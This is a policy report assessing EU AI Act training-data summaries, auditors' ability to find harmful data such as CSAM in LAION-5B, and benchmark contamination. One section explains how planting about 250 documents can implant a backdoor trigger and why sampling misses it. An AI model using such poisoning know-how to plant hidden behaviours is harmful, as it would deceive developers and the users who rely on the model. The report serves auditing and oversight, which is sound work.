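*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) breaks the EU template into 242 questions. For example, the template's single field for the provider's name and contact details becomes two questions. Forty-six questions concern data scraped from the web, 14 concern user data, and 30 concern the summary document itself, such as whether it follows the template's structure and whether readers can easily open it.

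An evaluator scores each question 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient, and 0 if it is missing or too unclear to use. The questions are weighted so that specific details about data sources count for more than general information. If a section had two completeness questions, with weights of 3 and 1, and the developer answered only the first, the section's completeness score would be 75%.

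Each question assesses one of six qualities. Scores for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency grade. Scores for accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness grade, which reflects whether a reader could act on the information. The researchers mainly had in mind readers enforcing legal rights, such as an author who suspects that a developer used their books. The grades measure the quality of the documentation, not the number of errors found in a model or its data. The evaluators had no access to the training data, so a false but plausible answer could earn full marks for correctness.

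One researcher scored the first documents and then went through the scores with a second. They recorded no disagreements, but that is weak evidence of reliability because the second researcher did not score anything independently. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that they did not ask copyright holders or other intended readers to try using the summaries. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness in AI, funded the work and employs Gahntz.

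It is also unclear how the lab combines the scores. Blankvoort and colleagues describe the overall result as the average of the section scores. A simple average of their published usefulness scores would be about 70% for SmolLM3, a small model from the company Hugging Face, and 83% for Bielik, a Polish model. The published totals reverse that order, with 86% for SmolLM3 and 71% for Bielik. Some sections must count for more than others, so small differences between grades don't mean much.

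Two other choices affect what the grades mean. The researchers treat the template's optional fields as compulsory, to reward developers who fill them in, so a developer can obey the law and still lose marks. They also leave out questions that do not apply, so a developer that ran no crawlers and used no customer data has fewer chances to do badly. Bria AI, for example, trained its image model only on licensed data, which the template covers with very few questions, and received an A for usefulness.

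### From five documents to eighty

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues could find only four summaries, for SmolLM3, Bielik, Bria 3.2 and Apertus (a family of models built by Swiss public research institutions). They also graded a "data summary card" that Microsoft had posted with its Phi-4 model. The card resembled the template, but Microsoft had not labelled it as a summary under the AI Act. The team found nothing from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

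In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), an article in Tech Policy Press, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published no summaries of their training data. Shortly before enforcement began, Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* collected summaries for 11 models from seven organisations, which by then included Google, Meta and OpenAI.

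On 7 August, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) included summaries from Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, none of which Maynard had found. By 2 December, the running list in the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had grown to 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. The lab also listed 46 models that it thought needed a summary but for which it could find none.

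The actual compliance rate may differ from the 63% (80 of 126 models) in these figures, because "missing" means only that the lab could not find a summary, and some may exist where nobody has looked. The lab also has to decide whether two versions of a model need separate summaries, which can change the count considerably. Google has 14 models on the missing list, more than any other company, partly because it covers whole families of models with a single document.

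The number of summaries found may also overstate compliance. Microsoft published 12 of the 16 summaries awaiting a grade, and some of these cover models as old as Phi-1, released in 2023, for which summaries were not due until August 2027. The true number of missing summaries could be higher than 46, because the list includes no models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot, although the lab had criticised the lack of summaries from Chinese developers in August.

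The timing suggests that the threat of fines prompted more summaries than the legal duty alone. Part of the growth came from developers releasing many new models during the year and from the lab getting better at finding summaries. Maynard suggests, more charitably, that most of the companies without early summaries were relying on the extra two years the law allows for older models. That cannot explain why Anthropic had no summary for Fable 5, which Maynard describes as its current flagship, because the model came out long after August 2025.

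### Open projects do better than leading developers

Small organisations that build their models from public data received the best grades. The table shows the lab's grades for some of these organisations and for selected models from larger developers.

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
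| Hugging Face | SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

Of the 64 graded summaries, 46 received a C+ or C for transparency. Grades for usefulness were lower, with 27 summaries at D+ or below and 11 at B+ or above. No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI scored above C+ on either measure.

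The gap is too wide to be explained by uncertainties in the scoring, but some of it reflects differences in the data the developers had to describe. Apertus and SmolLM3 relied on public datasets, which their developers could name and link to. According to Maynard, neither project used commercially licensed data, user data or data from its own crawlers. A company that used all three would find the form harder to fill in and have more secrets to protect.

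Developers that let people download their models do not always publish good summaries. Anyone can download Phi-4 or Mistral's Ministral 3 models, yet Phi-4 has the worst grades on the list and the Ministral models have a C on both measures. Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative set out to be open about their data as well as their models, and had much of the information ready before they filled in the form. Their summaries show that a developer can complete the template well, but are weaker evidence of whether a company with something to lose from disclosure would do so.

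Phi-4's grades are partly excusable. Microsoft released the model in December 2024, so no summary was due yet, and its newer MAI models have a C+ for transparency. Even so, some of the answers in the Phi-4 document were poor. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Medical researchers made similar mistakes when they ticked checklist items that their papers did not address.

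Individual developers' grades have barely changed from one model to the next. All six of OpenAI's graded summaries, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra and the image generator GPT Images 2.0, received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. All eight of Anthropic's received a D+ for usefulness. Microsoft's image models are a rare exception, with usefulness rising from D+ for MAI-Image-2 and 2.5 to C for version 2.6. Most of the growth since August has therefore come from developers publishing more documents of much the same quality.

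### What the summaries leave out

No official register lists the documents, so readers first have to find them. The AI Accountability Lab came across the pages used by Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident, and found OpenAI's summaries in a general help article about the AI Act rather than in its model documentation. Hugging Face published the SmolLM3 summary as an interactive web page, so Maynard had to extract the completed form from the page's source code. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend that the AI Office host all the summaries on a central site, much like the register of clinical trials.

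A reader may not be able to tell which models a summary covers. Google, for example, has used the label "Gemma/Gemini Pro family" in one document, although it trained the models in significantly different ways. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but apparently none for the related models Sol and Terra. If OpenAI built Sol from Luna, Sol might not have needed its own summary. The lab decided to treat such models as separate in future assessments because both are powerful enough to count as systemic risks under the Act. OpenAI could reasonably dispute that interpretation, but it could also have settled the question by stating how the models are related.

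Developers disclose especially little about web data. Most say they used Common Crawl, the free archive of web pages, but do not specify which version. The archive's operators regularly publish new snapshots with different pages, so readers cannot tell from the name alone which pages a developer could have used.

As of August, the lab had found no provider that listed the websites it had scraped, although the template calls for the top 10% of domains. Reddit had sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments to train Claude, but Anthropic's summaries gave no information about scraped domains. Mistral failed to name its crawlers. Site owners need a crawler's name to recognise it in their records or tell it to stay away.

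Confusion may account for some of the missing domains. MLex reports uncertainty about how to measure size and about whether developers should rank domains separately for text, images and other types of data or combine them. If a developer ranked all domains together by file size, video sites would take the top places and many text-only sites would drop off the list. The European Commission was preparing further guidance, according to MLex. Still, a developer unsure of the method could publish a list and explain how it made it, so leaving out the list altogether is much harder to justify.

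The lab also objected to wording that sounds informative but commits the developer to very little. Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a given date, without saying when it collected the rest. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a particular method to filter illegal content, so a reader cannot tell whether it filtered the data for the model in question. Some of the vagueness may come from lawyers who want one text to cover many models, but the template is for describing a specific model that the developer has already trained.

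The lab also found that none of the summaries named any of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. The section on illegal content in xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material, although that section is meant to cover such steps. xAI may have removed such material without saying so.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* tells copyright holders to expect "detailed descriptions of both public and private datasets". The summaries from leading developers fall well short of that. The lab concludes that most providers are trying to "box-tick their way out" of their obligations. That may be true of some, but the grades cannot establish intent. Even Hugging Face, which clearly made an effort, left out one field on synthetic data and put the information in the next one.

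### How developers and regulators have responded

Developers have said little in public about the gaps. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv in January 2026 that they were still working out what the rules required, and Mistral did not respond. The researchers also invited the four organisations that had published summaries by then to discuss their grades. Only the Apertus team had replied by the time of the paper. It accepted the problems the researchers had identified and planned to address them in its next summary. (The grade for Apertus v1.5 is nevertheless slightly lower for transparency, at B+ instead of A.)

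The European Commission began using its formal powers in late August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, on two sets of requests. The Commission asked some of the most advanced developers about security and safety, and asked more than 30 AI companies how they complied with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered earlier, informal questions about copyright. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately tell Euractiv whether they had received a request.

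A company that ignores a formal request can receive a second one, and then a fine if it still does not answer. The European Commission has moved faster than the FDA did under the trials law, but officials seem to have started with missing forms, which are the easiest failures to prove. A company that has published a vague summary may face less pressure than one that has published nothing, at least until the Commission decides how much detail is enough.

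### California's rule is harder to assess

AB 2013 has no official form, which makes it harder for outsiders to compare how developers comply. The AI Accountability Lab graded only the EU summaries, and its 242 questions would not transfer easily to AB 2013 disclosures because they follow the fields of the EU template.

A developer that operates in both markets could reuse much of its EU summary in California, including the information on data sources, use of synthetic data and approximate amount of data. California also asks for some details that the EU template does not directly cover, such as whether the datasets include personal information and why the developer cleaned them. These details could add to the public record even for models with an EU summary.

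xAI's conduct in Europe bears on its trade-secrets lawsuit in California, because the company has published EU summaries for Grok 4.5 and Grok Voice Think Fast. The two laws ask different questions, so xAI can consistently object to one and comply with the other. Even so, its EU summaries show that a developer can describe its training data in general terms and keep the details to itself. They support California's claim that such a duty is bearable, and also the suspicion that readers gain little from it.

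### What developers disclosed without a mandate

Developers described their training data before any law required it, usually in a model card, a short document explaining a model's purpose and performance. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024), cited by Blankvoort and colleagues, analyzed models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models for download, and found that only 44.2% had a model card. In those cards, developers filled in the training section most consistently and often neglected the model's limitations and evaluation. Most of these models came from individuals and small teams, so the figure is weak evidence about the largest companies.

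The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores the major developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and the models' effects. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025. The researchers had added questions and several companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, so the fall does not necessarily mean that the companies scored in both years had become more secretive. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

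The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index came out when hardly any large developer had published the training data summary required by the EU, so it gives a reasonable picture of what developers disclosed voluntarily. IBM scored highest, with 95 points out of 100, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in the middle.

In the EU grades, however, Grok 4.5 has a C for both transparency and usefulness, close to the grades of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, although xAI had volunteered much less than either company. The index covers many subjects besides training data, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. But a standard form may well have raised the minimum level of disclosure, because every company has to answer the same questions. Midjourney improved less, with a D for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

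The AI Accountability Lab could not find an EU summary for any of the four IBM Granite models it listed, even though IBM had the highest score in the voluntary index. IBM may have published the relevant information in another format, which would help a determined reader but would not meet the requirement to use the official template.

### How much new information did the mandate produce?

For Gemini 3 Pro, Google's model card can be compared with the summary it published later. Before the summary came out, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised the model card's paragraph on training data. In that paragraph, Google listed broad categories of sources, including synthetic data and data that it "acquires or generates in the course of its business operations", but disclosed almost nothing about their size or identity.

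The EU summary added a size band for each type of data, the date collection ended, and separate yes-or-no answers about licensed data, crawling, user data and synthetic data. These facts are easier to compare across companies than prose, but they are modest, and the lab gave the summary only a C for usefulness.

In Maynard's comparison of the 11 early summaries, every developer said it had used publicly available datasets, so that answer did not help to distinguish between them. The answers about user data were more informative. OpenAI and Meta said they had trained on user data, while the teams behind Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3 said they had not. OpenAI specified that it meant data from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, as opposed to logs of interactions with the model. Many readers will find this distinction unclear, because people use ChatGPT by interacting with a model.

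The size bands were much less informative. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.5, Muse Spark and SmolLM3 all fell into the top band for text, above 10 trillion tokens, even though SmolLM3 has only 3 billion parameters and is far less capable than the other three. Open Future had proposed that developers report exact amounts and the composition of their datasets. Its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* credits the AI Office with adopting Open Future's categories of data source but objects that the office replaced precise figures with broad ranges.

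The mandate has produced more documents and led companies that had volunteered very little to answer some standard questions. But most leading developers have added only a few ticked boxes and dates to descriptions they were already publishing. Nobody outside the companies has checked the answers against the training data, so a developer that wrongly ticked "no" for user data would receive the same grade as one that answered truthfully.

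## Could an auditor find harmful training data from a summary?

Outsiders have found harmful material in AI training data several times, each time by searching the data itself. They found illegal material, such as images of child sexual abuse, and private material, such as photographs of passports and credit cards. People can also plant text in training data to change how a model behaves. The investigators who found illegal images and personal records described their methods, so we can work out how far they would have got with only a completed EU template.

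### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a dataset of about 5.85 billion entries that the non-profit group LAION released in 2022 for training image models. Each entry contains a link to an image on the public web, the text that accompanied it, and details such as a score for how likely the image is to be unsafe. The dataset doesn't include the images, so anyone training on it has to download them. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, trained it on part of LAION-5B.

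In 2023, David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, searched the dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). His search, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), relied mainly on hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. Child-protection organisations keep lists of the hashes of known abuse images, so a researcher can find matches without looking at the images. This was essential because most American institutions may not legally view such images, even to verify them, according to a news report archived in the AI Incident Database.

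A cryptographic hash changes completely if the file changes at all, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays similar when somebody resizes or recompresses an image, so it can also find altered copies. Thiel used both, along with automatic classifiers and a search for images resembling ones already found, which turned up candidates not on any list. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the team reported the links to child-protection bodies in the United States and Canada, and the Canadian body confirmed matches where it could.

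404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports 3,226 suspected items, of which outsiders had validated 1,008. The validated items are about one in every 5.8 million entries. Thiel may have missed others, since he examined just over 32 million entries, less than 1% of the dataset, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023).

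LAION withdrew the dataset as soon as it learned of the findings. It complained that it had heard about them from Bloomberg only a day before publication, although the researchers had known for weeks or months. According to 404 Media, LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility of such images as early as 2021. They had tried to filter out such images before release.

LAION (2024) reports checking the whole dataset against about 16 million hashes from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, as well as hashes from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008, and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It also removed tens of millions of other entries that its filters had marked as suspicious. Owners of old copies can compare the two versions and delete whatever is missing from the new one, without learning which deleted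 links led to abuse images.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of links to abuse images in the dataset, and says it refutes claims that there were many thousands. Many of the links were probably dead by then, so the number that still led to such images may well have been lower. But the figure is an upper bound only for images that the organisations already knew about, because LAION matched cryptographic hashes, which miss altered copies and images that nobody has reported yet.

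Cleaning the dataset did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that an older version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had identified as the most popular model for generating explicit images, remained easily accessible until the company Runway ML took it down in late August 2024, eight months after Thiel's report.

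### Personal records in CommonPool

DataComp CommonPool, a later dataset of 12.8 billion links and captions, also comes from Common Crawl and overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited a random sample of 12.8 million entries, or 0.1% of the dataset. They used software to read the text inside images and searched that text and the captions for personal details. They then inspected the flagged images by hand, because the software often mistook random strings of digits for identity or account numbers.

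The researchers found credit cards with security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and children's birth certificates. To estimate how many real people's résumés the dataset contained, they began with 3,634 images that mentioned a term such as "resume" or "cover letter". Of these, 805 were legible job applications that did not look fake. They then searched online for each applicant and counted the 168 images that matched a public profile or news article on at least three details, such as job title, city and year of graduation.

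Multiplying by 1,000 gives an estimate of 168,000 for the full dataset, with a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. The true number is probably higher, because the keyword search missed some résumés and not every applicant has a public profile.

CommonPool's curators tried to protect privacy with software that blurs faces when users download the images. Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 entries and found 854 images with human faces that the original detector had missed entirely. They estimate from this sample that at least 100 million images in the full dataset contain unblurred faces. Most of those faces are very small, so the number of recognisable people is lower.

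The curators had been fairly open about these risks. They wrote in the dataset's documentation that "it is highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset", and published test results in which their detector found about 91% of faces. A careful reader could have predicted that many faces would remain visible, but nobody could have learned from the documentation that the dataset contained passports or well over 100,000 résumés. The EU template requires less than the curators volunteered, because providers don't have to report how well their filters work.

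### How far an auditor could get with the template

If a provider trained a model on one of these datasets and filled in the template correctly, an auditor's options would depend mainly on whether the provider had to name the dataset.

| Step in the audits | Provider names a public dataset | Source is private or unnamed |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the links or files | Yes, if they are still online | No |
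| Match images against lists of known abuse images | Yes, with a child-protection body's help | No |
| Search for personal details | Yes | No |
| Estimate totals from a random sample | Yes, for the dataset as published | No |
| Connect the dataset to a particular model | Yes | No |
| Confirm that the provider kept the harmful items | No | No |

Neither Thiel nor Hong's team needed a summary for the first four steps, because both datasets were already public. A summary would mainly help by connecting a dataset to a model. Hong and colleagues could not tell whether any popular commercial model had used CommonPool, since companies often don't disclose their training data. If the template had applied, a provider that relied heavily on CommonPool would have had to name it, and a person whose résumé was in the dataset would then have known which company to contact. The benefit would have been smaller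 for LAION-5B, because the developers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen had all voluntarily disclosed using parts of it.

Even with a dataset's name, the auditor may not see the same data as the provider. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample in April 2025, 21.4% of the image links failed, although all had worked two years earlier. Some sites had closed, and others had begun to block the download software. A provider that downloaded the images in 2023 could still hold some that auditors can no longer obtain. It may also have filtered out the images that the auditor finds, and the template requires it to describe only in general terms how it selected its data.

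A provider may not have to name a small dataset at all. NudeNet is a public collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build software for detecting nudity. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that nearly 680 of them were known or suspected child sexual abuse images or other harmful images of minors. A provider that trained on NudeNet and all of LAION-5B would not have to name NudeNet, because it would make up about 0.01% of the provider's public images, far below the 3% threshold. Yet abuse images were thousands of times more common in NudeNet than validated abuse images were in LAION-5B.

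NudeNet also shows that harmful images can remain in a public dataset for a long time. The dataset had been downloadable since June 2019, and the Canadian centre found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. Any of those researchers could have asked a child-protection body to check the files, but the images remained until the centre checked them itself and sent a removal notice.

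### Private and unnamed sources

If the harmful images came from a private collection, an outside auditor would have nothing to search. The template requires a general description of some private datasets, which could mention that a collection includes personal data. That might prompt a data-protection authority to ask questions, but the auditor still could not count or check the records. Licensed images are probably less risky than images scraped indiscriminately from the web, but even Bria AI's summary, which Blankvoort and colleagues graded A for usefulness, does not let outsiders verify what the company's images contain.

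Data that a provider scrapes itself should be easier to investigate because the template requires a list of the top 10% of domains, but domain names are poor clues to this kind of material. The Stanford team found that the abuse images in LAION-5B came from a wide range of sites, including mainstream social media. When LAION compared its links with the Internet Watch Foundation's list of known web addresses, it found only one match. Nearly all the other matches came from comparing the images. Most of the 168 résumés were on three large image-hosting domains that would appear in almost any web dataset, so an auditor could not have inferred from the domain names that the résumés were there.

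Investigators depend on details that only the developer may hold, as Amazon's case shows. In 2025, Amazon scanned data it had gathered for AI training and reported more than a million possible abuse images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes an official there who called the reports "inactionable" because Amazon had said almost nothing about where the images came from. Other AI companies had sent far fewer reports but included enough detail for the centre to pass on to the police. Amazon replied that it did not have the necessary information.

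US Senator Charles Grassley then asked Amazon for an explanation. Amazon (2026) disclosed that its scans had flagged 1,098,047 items, and that human reviewers had since found 99.60% of them to be false positives and confirmed 4,376 as abuse material. Amazon withdrew the other reports and gave the centre web addresses for the confirmed images where it had them. It said that before training any models, it had removed everything its scans flagged.

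The public therefore learned about these images from the centre, a journalist and a senator. AI Accountability Lab's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026) records that Amazon updated its EU summary for that model in July 2026, three months after the letter. The template did not require Amazon to include any of the figures, and without them a reader could not have discovered that the original reports overstated the problem roughly 250-fold, or that thousands of the images were real.

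### Why a few planted documents are hard to find

An attacker may need to plant very little text in training data to create a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data. If so, larger models would be harder to attack, because their developers train them on more text.

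Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

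The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled about 420,000 tokens. The table compares that amount with the total training text. The last row is a hypothetical corpus at the upper limit of the template's middle band, which is far larger than any corpus in the experiment.

| Total training text | Share planted | Size band in the EU template |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 0.0035% | 1 billion to 10 trillion |
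| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 0.00016% | 1 billion to 10 trillion |
| 10 trillion tokens (not tested) | 0.0000042% | 1 billion to 10 trillion |

A reader of the template could not tell these corpora apart, let alone notice the planted text. The threshold for naming public datasets is also far too high to help. If all 260 billion tokens came from public datasets, a provider could leave a dataset of up to 7.8 billion tokens unnamed, which is more than 18,000 times the length of the planted documents.

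The experiment has limits. Gibberish is a nuisance, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because it is easy to measure. The leading models also have far more than 13 billion parameters, and 250 documents might not be enough for them. In a separate test, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German weakened as they continued training on clean text. But when they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the number of planted examples again mattered more than their share of the data. An attack at that stage could be more dangerous, and the template requires little detail about fine-tuning data.

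Even an auditor who had all the training text would struggle. Hong and colleagues could rely on a sample of one entry in a thousand because personal records were common in CommonPool. A random sample of the same fraction of LAION-5B would contain, on average, only about one of the 1,008 validated abuse images. If 250 documents were planted in a dataset, such a sample would have a 78% chance of missing them all (0.999 to the power of 250). Auditors can use hash lists to search an entire dataset for known abuse images, but no such list exists for newly written text. Testing the model may not help either, because it behaves normally until it encounters the trigger.

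A summary could still be useful after someone else had discovered the planted text. If a security researcher traced the text to a public dataset, others could look up which providers had named that dataset and ask them to check their models. The same would be true of a newly discovered collection of abuse images. This works only if the summaries are specific enough. Many providers name Common Crawl without giving the version, so nobody could tell from the summary whether a provider had used a snapshot containing the planted pages.

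### Holding providers to what they write

Supporters of the template can reply that it helps even if it doesn't lead an auditor to every harmful item, because its field on illegal content requires each provider to describe publicly how it tried to remove such material. Without the field, a provider could say nothing about this. The European Commission expects providers to complete the form accurately and in good faith. A provider that falsely claimed to match its images against lists of known abuse material would risk a penalty if an employee or a court case exposed the lie.

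Experts can also judge the methods that a provider describes. LAION concluded from its own failure that the best available filters were not reliable enough alone, and recommended that anyone building a dataset from the web also use hash lists from child-protection organisations. If a provider mentions only keywords and classifiers, a regulator or journalist without access to the data can still reasonably ask why it didn't follow that advice. This is the strongest argument for the field.

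But a true description of a filter reveals little about what got through it. LAION had publicly described its filters in 2021, yet the dataset still contained the abuse images. Amazon could have written truthfully throughout 2025 that it scanned its data and removed whatever it found, even though more than 99% of what it flagged turned out to be harmless. The field requires only a "general description of measures taken", and wording such as Microsoft's "may use" is almost impossible to prove false.

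The field also covers only content that is illegal or unlawful under EU law, so a provider might not think to mention passports or résumés. Planted text may not be illegal, so a provider could complete the field fully and honestly without ever looking for it.

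## Could a summary show that a model was trained on its own tests?

Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. Contamination is the presence of those questions or answers in training data. It should be easier to look for than text planted by an attacker, because most benchmarks are public and an auditor knows what to search for.

### How test questions get into training data

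The simplest way for test questions to get into training data is for researchers to post a benchmark on a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face, where a developer's crawler collects it. Researchers also build benchmarks from material that was already public, such as Wikipedia articles, so a model may have trained on the source of a question before the benchmark existed. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that anyone who tests a model on its developer's servers also gives the developer the questions, which it may keep and use for training.

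A developer can't solve the problem by deleting the original file. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), new benchmarks soon spread to other repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets. A forum user may explain an answer in completely different words. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes experiments in which altered copies of test questions raised scores almost as much as clean training data on the same subject.

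Synthetic data can carry contamination from one model to another if the older model reproduces test answers it has memorised. The EU template helps a little, because providers must name the older model if it is on the market. An auditor who knew that the older model was contaminated would have a reason to test the newer one.

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) divides contamination into five types and says that keeping test questions private prevents only direct copying. One type arises during the test itself, for instance if a model can look up the answers online, so no description of training data could reveal it.

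### Who is misled by an inflated score

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text that included up to 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Ten copies or fewer made little difference, but scores jumped at around 100 copies. The contaminated models had memorised solutions without learning the mathematics, so when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to roughly zero, the same as for models that had never seen the test.

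The largest model in the experiment had only 344 million parameters, and 100 copies of the test made up about 2% of its training text. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but training on more fresh text weakened the effect. We therefore can't infer from this experiment how many copies would inflate a leading model's score.

Contaminated scores may not badly mislead a company choosing between models. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared the scores of 47 public models on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks. The two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.997), and no model moved more than three places. If every model has seen the same questions, all the scores rise together. There were exceptions, such as a Qwen model with an unexplained advantage of about 16 percentage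 points on the original wording of one maths benchmark. The models were fairly old, from families such as Llama 2 and Llama 3, so the ranking of today's models may be less reliable.

Contamination is a bigger problem for regulators and safety evaluators, who often need to know whether a model has reached a particular level of ability. It misleads them even if it raises every model's score equally. It could make a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of hacking skills, or safer than it is if the model has memorised refusals to the harmful requests in a public safety test. A company deciding whether a model is good enough to do a job has the same problem.

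### Searching the training text

The most direct check is to look for strings of words that appear in both the benchmark and the training text. An auditor chooses a length, such as eight words, and lists every string of that length in each question. A program then searches the training text for these strings, and the auditor flags any question with enough matches.

Suppose a benchmark includes the question "A baker sells 12 loaves on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday. How many loaves did she sell in total?" Its 21 words form 14 overlapping strings of eight words. A student has copied the first sentence onto a homework forum and added "I got 36, is that right?" The 13 copied words contain six of the 14 strings, so the auditor would flag the question under a rule that requires a third of the strings to match, but not under one that requires half.

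Suppose another page says, "The bakery sold a dozen loaves on Monday and double that on Tuesday, so 36 altogether." This page also reveals the answer, but the search misses it because the longest string it shares with the question is four words ("loaves on Monday and"). The search misses translations and summaries for the same reason. It can also flag harmless text. When Zhang and colleagues compared benchmarks with the Pile, a public training dataset, one match with a coding benchmark was part of a standard definition of a prime number.

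This method requires the training text, which the developers of fully open models publish. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, does so for its OLMo models. Searching so much text quickly takes special software. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that was scaled to a trillion tokens. It uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the text, sorted by the words that begin there. This puts all copies of a phrase next to one another, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has left to search, which takes about 40 halvings for a trillion positions.

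*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that starts from a model's answer instead. It finds the longest passages in the answer that also appear word for word in the training data (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). An auditor could use infini-gram to look for a test question in the training data, and OLMoTrace to see whether the model's solution repeats a page it trained on. A match shows that the model could have memorised the text, but doesn't prove that it did.

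Searches of open data have found serious contamination. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) describes a search of T4, an open collection of tables for training models, for the unusual column names in a test about women's employment. All 753 rows of the test were in T4, including the answers.

Even the name of a dataset can be enough to show this if the files are public. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) compares two collections of brain scans, one of which was a declared source for the other. Of the 3,264 images in the smaller collection, 2,670 (82%) had exact copies in the larger one. Anyone who trained a model on the larger collection and tested it on the smaller one would mostly be testing it on images from its training data.

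A completed EU template could give an auditor a similar lead if it names a large public dataset that contains a benchmark. But providers will almost never have to name the benchmark itself, because benchmarks fall far below the 3% threshold. The test problems in MATH total only about 1.4 million tokens, so a provider could deliberately download them, train on them and still complete the form correctly.

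California's AB 2013 counts testing as training, so a developer that lists a benchmark may have used it only to test the model.

### Testing the model from outside

Without the training text, an auditor has to look for signs of contamination in how the model behaves. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test based on the order of the questions. Many benchmarks list their questions in an arbitrary order, so a model that was not trained on the file should assign the published order no higher probability than a shuffled one. Training on the file may teach the model which question comes next, which would make the published order more probable.

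For a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the test works as follows:

1. The auditor divides the file into 50 groups of 20 consecutive questions.
2. For each group, the auditor adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each token, with the questions in their published order.
3. The auditor shuffles the 20 questions 51 times, calculates the total for each order and takes the average.
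4. The auditor subtracts this average from the total for the published order. A positive difference means that the model finds the published order more probable.
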